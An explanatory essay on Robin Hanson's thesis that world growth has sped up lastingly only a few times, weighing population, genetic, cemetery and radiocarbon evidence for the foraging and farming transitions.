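# Sudden, sustained increases in world economic growth: the three historical cases and what their rarity implies

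## What counts as a sudden, sustained increase in world growth

World product is the total value, at constant prices, of everything humanity produces in a year. At its modern pace, it grows roughly 4.6% a year and doubles about every 15 years. For most of the human past, it grew too slowly for anyone to notice. It grew about 0.03% per century among foragers and about 8% per century among the early farmers who came after them.

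Some economists think world growth accelerated continuously, because a larger population has more ideas and more ideas support a larger population, while others think growth was steady for long stretches, with a very few abrupt shifts between them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has defended the second view since the late 1990s. In its strongest form, his claim is that the growth rate of the human economy has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times in about two million years: with the first human foragers, with farming and with industry. That count is an interpretation of poor data. Hanson has given other numbers, and some critics doubt there were separate jumps at all.

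### Growth modes and doubling times

In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) described the history of world growth as a "sequence of exponential growth modes" and guessed that a faster mode might arrive within about 50 years. Hanson's growth modes are long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. Such growth is exponential, so the economy always takes the same number of years to double. Dividing 0.69 by the doubling time in years gives the yearly growth rate, so an economy that doubles every 15 years grows at 4.6% a year. A transition is the change from one mode to a much faster one.

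A few months later Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such modes to two million years of estimated world product. The doubling times below come from his May 2000 revision, and the growth rates and ratios are calculated from them.

| Growth mode | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
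| Animal brains | Size of the largest brain | 34 million years | 0.000002% | none earlier in this list |
| Foraging | World product, inferred from population | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 152 times |
| Farming | World product, inferred mostly from population | 909 years | 0.076% | 246 times |
| Industry, as observed | World product | 15 years | 4.6% | 61 times |
| Industry, as fitted | World product | 6.3 years | 11% | 144 times |

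The last two rows give rival figures for the same mode. Hanson combined the modes with a formula that lets a new mode take over quickly or slowly. In the best fit, industry takes over so slowly that its contribution does not exceed the older economy's until 2020. On that reading, the 15-year doubling time reflects a transition still under way, and growth should keep rising towards 11% a year. Growth has not come close to that rate. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson described growth between 1950 and 2003 as relatively steady and used the 15-year figure and a speed-up of about 60. The earlier paper's main claim, that each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, holds for industry only with the 6.3-year figure.

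Hanson also tried a simpler fit that adds the modes together. It needed four modes for the human economy, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year mode dominates from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson could find no natural interpretation for it. He thought, probably correctly, that it appeared only because the growth rate of a simple sum changes too abruptly to match the slow start of industrial growth. Anyone who treated this mode as real would count two increases in the growth rate, about fifteenfold and then about fourfold, where Hanson counts one industrial revolution.

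The animal row measures the growth of the largest brain rather than of an economy. Fossils suggest that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and that the ratio of brain volume to the two-thirds power of body volume doubled about every 50 million. The growth rate of the largest brain is the second rate plus two-thirds of the first, or 1/50 + (2/3)(1/70) ≈ 1/34, which means a doubling about every 34 million years. Hanson included the figure as a reference point for what came before humans, and conceded that it "isn't directly comparable" with the others.

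### World, sustained and sudden

The test applies to the world total, which rules out regional booms. If a region that makes 5% of world product raises its growth from 4% to 10% a year, the world's growth rate goes up by only 0.3 percentage points. To double the present world rate of 4.6% on its own, the region would have to grow by about 97% a year. A change can start in one place and still count. Farming began with a small minority of perhaps four million people, and it counts because farming populations grew so fast that they soon made up most of humanity.

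"Sustained" rules out booms that fade, as most did before industry. The economic historian Mokyr (2018) describes growth over some 97% of recorded history as "slow, intermittent, and reversible". Hanson sets no minimum length for a mode, but in his fit world product doubled about nine times under foraging, between seven and eight times under farming and more than nine times so far under industry. A later version of the paper, Hanson (2000), gives the growth within each mode as a factor of a few hundred. The farming doublings took nearly 7,000 years, while ten doublings at the industrial pace take 150. A century of faster growth might therefore be most of a mode or a brief fluctuation, depending on the period. If the farming economy had grown at twice its usual rate for a hundred years, world product would have been about 8% higher at the end. Ancient population estimates are too imprecise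 to reveal a difference of that size.

Hanson calls a transition sudden if it took much less time than the previous growth mode needed to double. In the IEEE Spectrum article he put the switch to farming at a few millennia and the switch to industry at a few centuries, and he counted both as sudden. Farming clearly qualifies, since a few thousand years is one or two percent of the 224,000 years the previous economy took to double. Industry qualifies by a far narrower margin, because a few centuries is about a third of the farming economy's doubling time of 909 years. For the first humans, almost any change would qualify, because the previous doubling time was 34 million years, 17 times the entire two-million-year history of the human line. The test is strict for a future transition, because a switch away from today's economy would have to finish in well under 15 years.

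A relative test of this kind does not reliably distinguish a jump from a smooth acceleration. Suppose the percentage growth rate simply rises in proportion to the size of the economy, a pattern known as hyperbolic growth. An economy that starts with a 909-year doubling time would then need about 1,290 years to reach sixty times its starting growth rate. That is longer than one doubling time, so the full acceleration fails the test. But most of the acceleration comes at the end. The rise from ten to sixty times the starting rate takes only about 110 years, and an observer who dated the transition from the beginning of that rise would call it sudden. The result therefore depends on the start date chosen for the transition, and for the older transitions nobody knows that date with any precision.

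### Estimating output before 1800

Nobody kept accounts of world product in 1700 or earlier. Economic historians have direct estimates for the last century or two. For earlier periods, they estimate the population and assume a standard of living.

The assumption comes from the theory of the Malthusian economy. Suppose a better plough raises the harvest. Families eat more, more of their children survive, and the population grows, dividing the harvest into smaller shares until income per person is back near subsistence. World product is population times income per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. In a Malthusian economy, income per person barely grows over long periods, so population growth can stand in for economic growth. The foraging doubling time in the table is therefore a doubling time of the human population, and the farming one very nearly so. Hanson's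 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list, dates the end of this regime to the last century or so, when wealth began to grow faster than population. Population growth has understated economic growth since then.

In 1998, Brad DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, used this reasoning to estimate world product over time. According to Hanson, DeLong started with other scholars' population estimates and assumed a linear relation between population growth and income per person, which seems to hold when incomes are low. Since better-fed populations grow faster, he could infer income per person from the growth rate, then multiply it by population to get world product. For recent times he used the standard estimates of output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls the income figures for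 earlier periods crude but finds the series as a whole plausible.

The series is much less reliable for earlier periods. The figures for roughly the last two centuries rest on estimates of output. Between 10,000 BC and the start of those estimates, they rest on a historical atlas of population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, together with DeLong's assumption about incomes. For the period before 10,000 BC, DeLong used figures for three dates from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, which Hanson discarded as forty-year-old speculation. Hanson replaced them with populations of about 10,000 around two million BC and about half a million at 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points, two of which cover more than 99% of the time span.

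The foraging mode's apparently precise doubling time of 224,000 years depends on these two figures and the estimate of about four million people on the eve of farming. The three numbers fit steady growth. Going from 10,000 to half a million takes 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or about 221,000 years each, and going from half a million to four million takes three doublings in 740,000 years, or about 247,000 years each. But the estimate of half a million applies to some time between one million and 500,000 BC, and Hanson simply chose the midpoint, 750,000 BC. If the true date was one million BC, the doubling time rose from about 177,000 years to 330,000, so growth slowed. If it was 500,000 BC, the doubling time fell from about 266,000 years to 163,000, so growth sped up. John Hawks and colleagues, whose genetic study Hanson relied on, said only that they could not reject exponential growth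 over the period, which is a much weaker claim than that growth was exponential.

None of this casts doubt on the gap between foraging and farming, since a factor of 246 would still be large if the foraging rate were off by a factor of two or three. But the data cannot support the claim that growth *within* the foraging era was constant, which Hanson's picture of long, steady modes also requires.

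Assuming that incomes stayed near subsistence before 1800 also biases the series, because a society that grew richer for some centuries without growing in population would barely affect it. Growth can also be measured with an index of technology instead of world product. In a later essay, DeLong discusses one that multiplies income per person by the square root of population, though he writes that he is not firmly committed to the square root and asks whether anyone has a better idea. On such an index, with incomes flat, the growth rates of foraging and farming would both halve, so the ratio between them would stay the same. The jump to industry would look larger, by up to a factor of two, because part of modern growth has taken the form of higher incomes.

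### How many increases

Farming and industry appear in every version of Hanson's list, but the versions differ in how far back they go and in whether they give the number of cases as a minimum or a maximum.

In the revision of May 2000, Hanson wrote that the world economy had seen "at least three dramatic transitions to much faster growth modes". His table lists them as the transitions from growing animal brains to foraging, from foraging to farming, and from farming to industry. The 2004 essay that Finney circulated is vaguer, and says the causes that have changed growth rates can be counted on one hand. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson wrote that the next transition would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth, depending on how you count". The low count includes only farming and industry. The high count adds the arrival of the first protohumans and, before that, the arrival of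 animals, which would have ended an era defined by the growth of the universe itself. He called both additions very speculative.

The claim that there have been at most three such increases goes back at least to 12 November 2008, when Hanson opened an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, over whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson's opening post considers sets of tools that people use to improve the other tools in the set, and calls a burst of such improvement a storm. He wrote that "no more than three storms" in all of human history had been large and sustained enough to change world growth rates substantially, but he did not name them there. Six days later Yudkowsky quoted a list of Hanson's with "perhaps four" entries: animal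 brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. The two counts agree because the first covers only human history, which excludes animal brains. Yudkowsky thought the list was wrong because farming set too low a standard for inclusion.

Hanson has since moved between these counts. In a September 2016 interview, which appears in Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One*, he divided human history into "three great ages" of steady growth, with transitions that each took less than a previous doubling time. Three ages have only two transitions between them, so a third increase has to be the start of the first age. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson (2022) returns to "(at least) four", this time counting meta-innovations, which are changes in how people or other organisms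 try out new things and spread the better ones. He lists four: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. He gives the speed-up from natural selection as infinite, because it raised the rate of innovation from roughly zero, and gives factors between 60 and 240 for the others.

Counting three increases requires leaving out everything before humans and treating the appearance of humans as an increase in growth, even though there was no earlier economy for it to speed up. Farming and industry each made an existing human economy grow faster, but the first increase compares the growth of a human population with the growth of the largest animal brains, which are different quantities. Someone who rejects that comparison is left with two increases.

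## The first increase: early humans, from about two million years ago

The case for counting the first increase depends on Hanson's reason for joining a series of brain sizes to a series of population figures. He argues that an economy of human-like creatures could not start growing until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. Because he thinks brain size was the last requirement to be met, he treats its growth as the relevant growth before humans. The data come from a 1983 paper by the palaeontologist Dale Russell on the chances of intelligent life elsewhere. They imply that the largest brain has doubled in size about 16 times in the roughly 550 million years since animals became common in the fossil record.

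This argument about a precondition may explain why people appeared so late, but it doesn't make brain size a kind of output. The resulting speed-up of 152 times depends heavily on what is measured. If we use brain size for both humans and animals, the speed-up is only about 11 times. The earliest members of the human line had brains of about 860 cubic centimetres and people today have about 1,350, which is two-thirds of a doubling in two million years, or one doubling every three million. If we use population for both, there is no sensible ratio, because a typical animal species spreads until it fills its habitat and then stops growing.

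Russell's two trends, in the mass of the largest animal and in brain size relative to body size, may also come from different species. Today whales have the largest bodies and humans have the largest brains for their size, so adding the trends may give a brain size that no animal has had.

The comparison supports only the loose claim that large brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and that the animals that combined them with hands then multiplied on a much shorter timescale. It is too rough to justify a factor of 152, but Hanson uses that figure as one of three past speed-ups when he projects the next one.

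### How many people there were

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson calculates the growth rate of the foraging era by assuming that the population grew fairly steadily from 10,000 to four million. Those two figures can't test the assumption, because an exponential curve fits any two population figures exactly. His middle figure, half a million people at 750,000 BC, allows one comparison of growth between an earlier and a later interval. That comparison depends on an uncertain date and on population figures that are even less certain.

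The anthropologist Kenneth Weiss calculated the half million in 1984 by multiplying the area that people seem to have occupied by 0.28 people per square kilometre, a density often seen among recent hunter-gatherers. Because he fixed the density in advance, his method can detect people spreading onto new land but not people living more closely together. Another team assumed a lower density and estimated 125,000 people for the same period. As for the starting figure of 10,000, Hawks and colleagues concede in their 2000 paper that nobody can directly estimate with any certainty how many humans there were just after the species began.

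Even the population estimate for 10,000 BC, just before farming began, is uncertain. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses an error margin of plus or minus 100% for that estimate and all earlier ones. The table shows the doubling times that result from changing one population figure at a time.

| Change to Hanson's figures | Doubling time, 2 million to 750,000 BC | Doubling time, 750,000 to 10,000 BC |
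|---|---|---|
| None | 221,000 years | 247,000 years |
| 1,000 people at the start | 139,000 years | 247,000 years |
| 100,000 people at the start | 538,000 years | 247,000 years |
| 125,000 people at 750,000 BC | 343,000 years | 148,000 years |
| 8 million people at 10,000 BC | 221,000 years | 185,000 years |

Weiss also estimated that 1.3 million people were alive in the Middle Palaeolithic (roughly 300,000 to 40,000 years ago), a figure that Hanson's series omits. If we place it at 150,000 BC, the population doubled every 435,000 years before then and every 86,000 years afterwards. For growth to have been steady, the population would have had to reach 1.3 million around 410,000 BC, before the Middle Palaeolithic began. So Weiss's estimates, which are also the source of Hanson's middle figure, suggest at face value that growth sped up during the foraging era.

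### What the genes of living people can show

Hawks and colleagues tested whether steady growth fits the genetic variation found in people today. Geneticists describe such variation by an effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation as fast as the real one did. Over many generations, this is a harmonic mean across generations, so the smallest ones count most. For a population that grows exponentially from N₀ to N₁, the harmonic mean is about N₀ × ln(N₁/N₀). Growth from 10,000 to six million gives 10,000 × 6.4, or 64,000, the figure the team reports. Assuming one breeder for every three people, they estimated an effective size of about 21,000. Earlier researchers had inferred 17,500 from Alu insertions, short pieces of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome.

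The two numbers are close, but the test is weak because a population that stayed at 64,000 for the whole two million years would also have passed it. Several other genes in the review showed no sign of expansion before 10,000 years ago, and the team suggested that natural selection had distorted their evidence. The team also thought the exponential model was too simple to be an accurate history, since people had largely abandoned parts of Europe and southern Africa at various times.

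According to the paper, neutral genetic variation clearly older than two million years would refute a small founding population at that time. In 2000 nobody had found any. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) analyzes a set of DNA regions, 19% of which have common ancestors more than two million years old. To explain that share, it assumes an effective population size of 100,000 that fell suddenly to 10,000, and dates the fall to about 980,000 years ago. On those assumptions, Hanson's starting figure is at least ten times too low, and growth over the first million years was slow or absent.

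Hawks was much firmer about what happened after the founding. University of Michigan's *Study puts ‘Eve theory’ of human evolution to rest* quotes him as saying there was "no later time when the size of the human species became small again". Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, claimed to have found such a time. They analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people using the site frequency spectrum, a count of how many genetic variants occur once in the sample, how many occur twice, and so on. Past population size affects this spectrum because family lines, traced back in time, reach common ancestors sooner when there are fewer people. Their program, FitCoal, looks for the population history whose predicted spectrum best matches the real one. The best match had only about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The New York Times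 (2023) reported that the team estimated a loss of 98.7% of human ancestors at the start of this bottleneck, which implies nearly 100,000 breeding individuals beforehand.

If this had happened to the whole human population, Hanson's foraging rate would be wrong. With three people for every breeding individual, fewer than 4,000 people would have been alive 813,000 years ago. To reach four million by 10,000 BC, the population would have had to double ten times, about once every 80,000 years. Farming would then have sped up growth by a factor of about 88 instead of 246.

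But the genes of living people record only the history of their ancestors. The archaeologist Nick Ashton objects in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* that numerous sites in Africa and Eurasia date from the supposed crash. Hu and colleagues replied that the people then living in Eurasia may have left no descendants among modern humans. If so, the sites would be consistent with the genetic evidence, and Hanson's estimate of half a million, which is based on inhabited land, could be roughly right even if our own ancestors nearly died out.

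Other geneticists doubt there was a crash at all. The original analysis found the signal only in African populations, although the ancestors of African and non-African populations separated less than 100,000 years ago and should share any earlier bottleneck. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, used another program, mushi, to construct a gentler population history with almost the same predicted spectrum. They simulated genomes from that history and analysed them with three methods. Relate and MSMC2, which use more genetic information than the spectrum contains, roughly recovered the mild decline. FitCoal inferred a severe crash that was not in the simulated history, even when given the exact expected spectrum. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck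 fits the real data worse than one without it.

The original team has answered some of this in *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026), which compared both programs with the average of ten billion simulations. FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories of the spectrum, while mushi's estimates deviated by about two orders of magnitude. In simulated data that contained a crash, FitCoal found it and mushi did not. The team now reports no significant difference between African and non-African populations. If mushi's errors carried over into the gentle history that Deng and colleagues built with it, their test is less convincing. But the complaint was that FitCoal could find a crash in data that contain none, and finding a real one doesn't rule that out. The bottleneck looks more likely to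 be an artefact than a real event, though the dispute is still open.

Even without the crash, the evidence doesn't show steady growth. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reconstructs effective population size from 14 whole genomes and finds a decline from two million to 500,000 years ago, followed by a recovery by 200,000 years ago. Its method assumes that humans formed one randomly mating population. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (2025) gets a better fit with a model in which two lineages separated and later mixed, and one went through a sharp bottleneck after the split. Further back, the methods start to become unreliable. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* finds a steep change in population size 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago but treats it as a likely artefact. At 25 years per generation,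 that is 1.5 to two million years ago, around when the first increase is supposed to have happened.

### What might have caused it

Fossils show an abrupt change around two million years ago. Average brain size rose from about 475 to 860 cubic centimetres, and bodies grew larger and legs longer. Hawks and colleagues connect these changes with eating meat, foraging over wider areas, dividing up that work and sharing food. But they date the first significant spread beyond Africa to half a million years or more after the new species appeared, and they think its population may have stayed small until then. If so, the faster growth began later than the new anatomy.

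Stone tools are too old to explain the change by themselves, because the first ones appeared more than half a million years before it. Fire may be too recent. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has argued that cooking made the larger body and brain possible, but the earliest widely accepted traces of controlled fire are only about a million years old. Hanson ranks fire, along with writing and computers, well below the innovations that started new growth modes. Tools and fire also don't easily explain why the growth was sustained. A better diet lets the same land feed more people, but the population stops growing when it reaches the new limit. Growth that continues for two million years needs some process that keeps producing improvements.

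Cumulative culture could be such a process. People copy skills from one another, improve them a little and pass them on, so a group comes to know far more than any member could have invented alone. Hanson (2022) lists human culture as the meta-innovation for this step, while Yudkowsky puts more weight on the brain itself. Of the candidates, cumulative culture comes closest to a single factor, but it depends on several of the others: brains good at imitation, groups that cooperate enough to share what they know, and eventually language. The timing is also a problem, because handaxes changed very little for more than a million years. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools over the past 3.3 million years and found clear signs of accumulation only from about 600,000 years ago.

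Nobody knows when language began. Roodman treats its emergence as a possible break in the growth process and mildly prefers to start his data at 10,000 BC, partly to avoid it. When he included earlier figures, an economy starting at one million BC had a 98% chance of never taking off in his fitted model. He suggests that the model may not be able to fit growth before and after language with the same parameters. If language did change the growth process, it might mark a separate increase, much later than the first humans.

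### A later step within the foraging era

The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued that a genetic change affecting the brain about 50,000 years ago made fully modern behaviour possible, including art, ornaments and more varied tools. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this idea in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They found the supposed signs of modernity, such as blades, bone tools, fishing, pigments and long-distance exchange, scattered across Africa over more than 200,000 years. They argued that the change looks sudden only in Europe, because modern humans arrived there with much of this behaviour already developed.

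Their evidence makes a single cognitive switch 50,000 years ago hard to defend, but whether it shows steady accumulation is less clear. Hawks and colleagues reviewed much of the same African record and noticed that many innovations, including barbed bone points from Katanda in central Africa dated to about 80,000 years ago, stayed local and then disappeared. They suggested that the variety of innovations reflected denser populations.

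The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism for this in 2004. In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies fall short by a typical amount α, and β measures how widely the results vary. Average skill changes by −α + β(0.577 + ln N) per generation, so it rises only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). This threshold is about 1,700 learners when α is eight times β, and about 12,400 when α is ten times β. Below it, people gradually lose the skill. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, where people gave up bone tools and fishing after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

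In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used a related model to argue that population density could explain when modern behaviour appeared in different regions, without any change in the brain. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) question whether people learn in the way these models assume, and argue that evidence from recent hunter-gatherers does not consistently link larger populations with more complex tools. The mechanism is plausible, but the archaeological case for it is weak, particularly because researchers often infer ancient population density from the same kinds of remains that density is meant to explain.

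Hanson's series couldn't reveal a late increase in the growth rate, because it has no figures between 750,000 and 10,000 BC. Suppose the population was one million in 60,000 BC. It would then have taken 690,000 years to double once and only 50,000 years to double twice more. The growth rate would have risen 28-fold without changing any of Hanson's figures. Genetic evidence doesn't directly support such a surge. The reconstruction in *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* shows effective population sizes falling between 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. Among Europeans and Asians, they fell to less than a tenth of their earlier peak. But much of that fall reflects the small size of the groups that left Africa, and a few founders can have many descendants without restoring the lost genetic variation.

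## The second increase: farming

Farming is the first of the three increases with a human population both before and after it, so comparing growth rates no longer depends on brain sizes. Its timing is puzzling because people were growing crops soon after 10,000 BC, but the usual estimates of world population hardly rise for another five thousand years.

### A slow start in several regions

The earliest known farmers lived in the Fertile Crescent, which curves from the Jordan valley through southern Turkey to western Iran. They were sowing wild wheat and barley by about 9500 BC. People in at least six other regions took up farming independently. They domesticated millet and rice in China, squash and maize in Mexico, potatoes and llamas in the Andes, taro and bananas in New Guinea, pearl millet in West Africa, and sunflowers and goosefoot in eastern North America. Mexican squash dates from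 about 8000 BC, the first North American crops from about 3000 BC and West African millet from about 2500 BC.

The change was slow everywhere. Wild wheat drops its grain when ripe, while domesticated wheat holds it until someone threshes it. Domesticated wheat took some two thousand years to become the majority in the Fertile Crescent. *The Impact of Transitions to Agriculture*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes hundreds or even thousands of years in which people foraged, hunted and farmed at the same time, with farming gradually taking a larger share.

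Farming spread partly because foragers copied it and partly because farmers moved. Ancient DNA shows that most early farmers in Europe descended from Anatolian migrants, not from local foragers. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) fits a model of the two groups to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, Japan and Iberia. In all three places, the harm to foragers became noticeable once there were roughly one to two farmers for every ten foragers.

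A small group that grows quickly can take a very long time to affect the world total. If farmers made up half of the world's five million people in 4850 BC and had always doubled every 900 years, there would have been only about 50,000 of them in 10,000 BC, or roughly 1% of humanity. Hanson explains the delay this way, as an old and a new economy existing side by side, and notes that farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before they dominated.

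### When world growth sped up

The growth rates below come from population figures in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer took the figures from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which DeLong also used.

| Interval | Population at start and end, millions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.0045% | 15,500 years |
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 to 7 | 0.034% | 2,060 years |
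| 4000–3000 BC | 7 to 14 | 0.069% | 1,000 years |
| 3000–2000 BC | 14 to 27 | 0.066% | 1,060 years |
| 2000–1000 BC | 27 to 50 | 0.062% | 1,120 years |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 to 100 | 0.139% | 500 years |
| 500–200 BC | 100 to 150 | 0.135% | 510 years |
| 200 BC–AD 1 | 150 to 170 | 0.062% | 1,110 years |
| AD 1–200 | 170 to 190 | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| AD 200–400 | 190 to 190 | 0 | none |
| AD 400–600 | 190 to 200 | 0.026% | 2,700 years |
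| AD 600–800 | 200 to 220 | 0.048% | 1,450 years |
| AD 800–1000 | 220 to 265 | 0.093% | 740 years |

The acceleration came between 5000 and 3000 BC, when the growth rate rose about fifteenfold. The rate then stayed very steady for three thousand years, doubled in the first millennium BC and fell back. In the first millennium AD, the population grew at a rate that would double it every 1,560 years, more slowly than in any of the three millennia after 4000 BC. Hanson's doubling time of 909 years is therefore an average over periods with very different growth rates. The largest errors in his fit are swings lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which his model is not meant to explain.

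In Hanson's preferred fit, farming overtakes foraging in 4856 BC, and in the simpler fit it does so in 4700 BC. The preferred fit combines the foraging part of the economy, x, and the farming part, y, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is plain addition, and larger values make the switch sharper. The best-fitting value for the switch to farming is 2.4. At that value, world growth takes about 2,400 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the way from the old rate to the new one, compared with about 5,800 years under plain addition. Hanson suggests that the switch was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour.

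That sharpness depends heavily on the estimate for 5000 BC. Rounding alone makes the first row of the table very uncertain. If "4 million" means anything from 3.5 to 4.5 million and "5 million" anything from 4.5 to 5.5 million, the doubling time could be as short as 7,700 years, or there could have been no growth. Experts disagree by much more than this. DeLong found that long-run population estimates were close together except around 5000 BC, where Blaxter's was about eight times the others. With 40 million people in 5000 BC, the population would have doubled every 1,500 years between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC, then almost stopped growing until 1000 BC. The acceleration would have come at the beginning of farming, without the long delay.

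The other estimates agree partly because they share sources, so a dozen matching curves may reflect only one or two people's judgement about 5000 BC. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes several widely cited series, including Kremer's, as essentially combinations of six older datasets. Jones (1999) reused Kremer's figures in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable*.

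The size of the jump is as uncertain as its date. Kremer's table, using Deevey's old estimates, gives a growth rate of 0.0031% a year between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. Compared with that rate, the 0.066% annual growth from 4000 to 1000 BC is a 21-fold increase rather than a 246-fold one. Hanson had reason to drop Deevey's numbers. But if growth had already sped up late in the Ice Age, which his own series could not show, part of the increase he credits to farming came earlier.

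### A higher ceiling or a faster rate

Land under wheat feeds many more people than the same land under wild plants. Like better tools or fire among foragers, this alone would raise the level of population but not its long-run growth rate. In *A model of long-term population growth*, Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024) set growth per person equal to r − Sp/K, where r is the fastest possible growth rate, p is population, K is what the land can yield and S measures the costs of living together. Population stops growing when p reaches rK/S. If farming doubles K once, growth jumps, then returns to zero once population has doubled. For growth to last thousands of years, K has to keep rising.

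A one-time gain can look like a lasting increase in growth if it spreads slowly enough. Suppose farming allowed land to support a hundred times as many people, and farmers took 6,000 years to bring it to all the suitable land. The population would double 6.6 times, or about once every 900 years, and the record would look much like Hanson's farming mode. If the gain was one-time, though, growth should stop when the good land runs out. Growth did stall after AD 200, which might suggest a one-time gain, but Kremer's population figures then rise from 265 million in 1000 to 425 million in 1500, doubling about every 730 years, despite the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. That recovery suggests a lasting increase but does not prove one, because farmers were still clearing forest in northern Europe and southern China.

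There are good reasons to expect farming to keep raising the ceiling. Farmers multiply the species they eat, whereas foragers deplete them. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) describes this as a shift from predation to a relationship that benefits both sides. Farmers also select better seed each year, and settled people can accumulate cleared fields, terraces, canals and stores of grain, which nomads can't carry with them. Denser settlement exposes more people to each new idea, and a larger population contains more potential inventors, which is the basis of Kremer's growth model.

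Settled life also allowed shorter intervals between births. A mobile forager who has to carry her children usually spaces them three or four years apart, and frequent breastfeeding helps to delay the next pregnancy. A settled mother can wean a child earlier on porridge and have another sooner. This lets a population fill new land quickly, but once the land is full, extra births lead to extra deaths. Shorter intervals can therefore explain a burst of growth after farming arrives more easily than seven thousand years of growth.

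### Cemeteries and genes

Evidence for the burst in population growth comes from cemeteries. In a growing population, each generation of children is larger than the last, so a larger share of the dead are young. The French demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel measured the share of skeletons aged 5 or over that were aged 5 to 19, leaving out younger children because their bones survive poorly. He ordered the cemeteries by how long ago farming had reached each place and found that the share of young skeletons rose sharply after it arrived. In *When the World's Population Took Off* (2011), he estimated that farming had added about two births per woman, and he called the change the Neolithic demographic transition.

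Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, repeated the analysis on a larger set of European cemeteries. The share of young skeletons was 0.164 before farming and 0.268 after it. The rise correlated with an increase in the number of radiocarbon dates, which is separate evidence of population growth. The growth lasted about 720 years, and the radiocarbon dates show that populations generally collapsed within centuries of farming's arrival. A one-time rise in the ceiling can explain why growth stopped, but for numbers to then fall, the population must have overshot the ceiling or the ceiling must have dropped.

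Growth rates can't be calculated from cemeteries alone, because the same skeletons don't show how much mortality changed. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, calculate that a population with the death rates of modern foragers needs 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04% a year, and 4.15 to grow twice as fast. At those death rates, two extra births per woman would make a population grow by about 1.5% a year, or tens of thousands of times over in 720 years. Populations grew far less than this, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births. The likely reasons are crowding, diseases caught from animals and dependence on a few crops.

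Genetic data give a more direct estimate. In *Rapid, global demographic expansions after the origins of agriculture*, Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain (2011) used complete mitochondrial genomes, which people inherit only from their mothers, to reconstruct the growth of lineages associated with farmers and of those associated with foragers. They found that populations in Europe, southeastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa expanded around the time farming arrived in each region, growing about five times as fast as in earlier expansions of foragers.

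A factor of five is far below Hanson's 246, but the geneticists compared farmers with foragers who were also expanding, while Hanson's foraging rate includes periods of stagnation and decline. The sorting of lineages may also exaggerate farming's effect, because lineages common among farmers today are disproportionately the ones that grew. Zahid and colleagues cite other genetic studies that place the main expansion before farming.

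### The radiocarbon evidence

Zahid and colleagues made the strongest case that farming did not raise the growth rate. They gathered 7,900 radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites in Wyoming and Colorado. More people leave more hearths and rubbish, so the number of dates from each period is a rough guide to relative population. Because each date has a margin of error, the team added up the probabilities that the dates fell in each year, then corrected the total for the greater loss of older material. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by 0.041% a year, plus or minus 0.003%, doubling every 1,700 years. Published data for Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm, gave a similar rate.

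Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, accepted the result and called population growth perhaps the most telling measure of evolutionary success. If the result holds worldwide, the growth rate still jumped considerably, since 0.04% a year is about 130 times Hanson's rate for the foraging era. The jump must have been fairly recent, because a population growing at that rate to one billion in 1800 would have had only a few members 50,000 years ago. But the jump would have come to both foragers and farmers with the end of the Ice Age, so farming would not be its cause.

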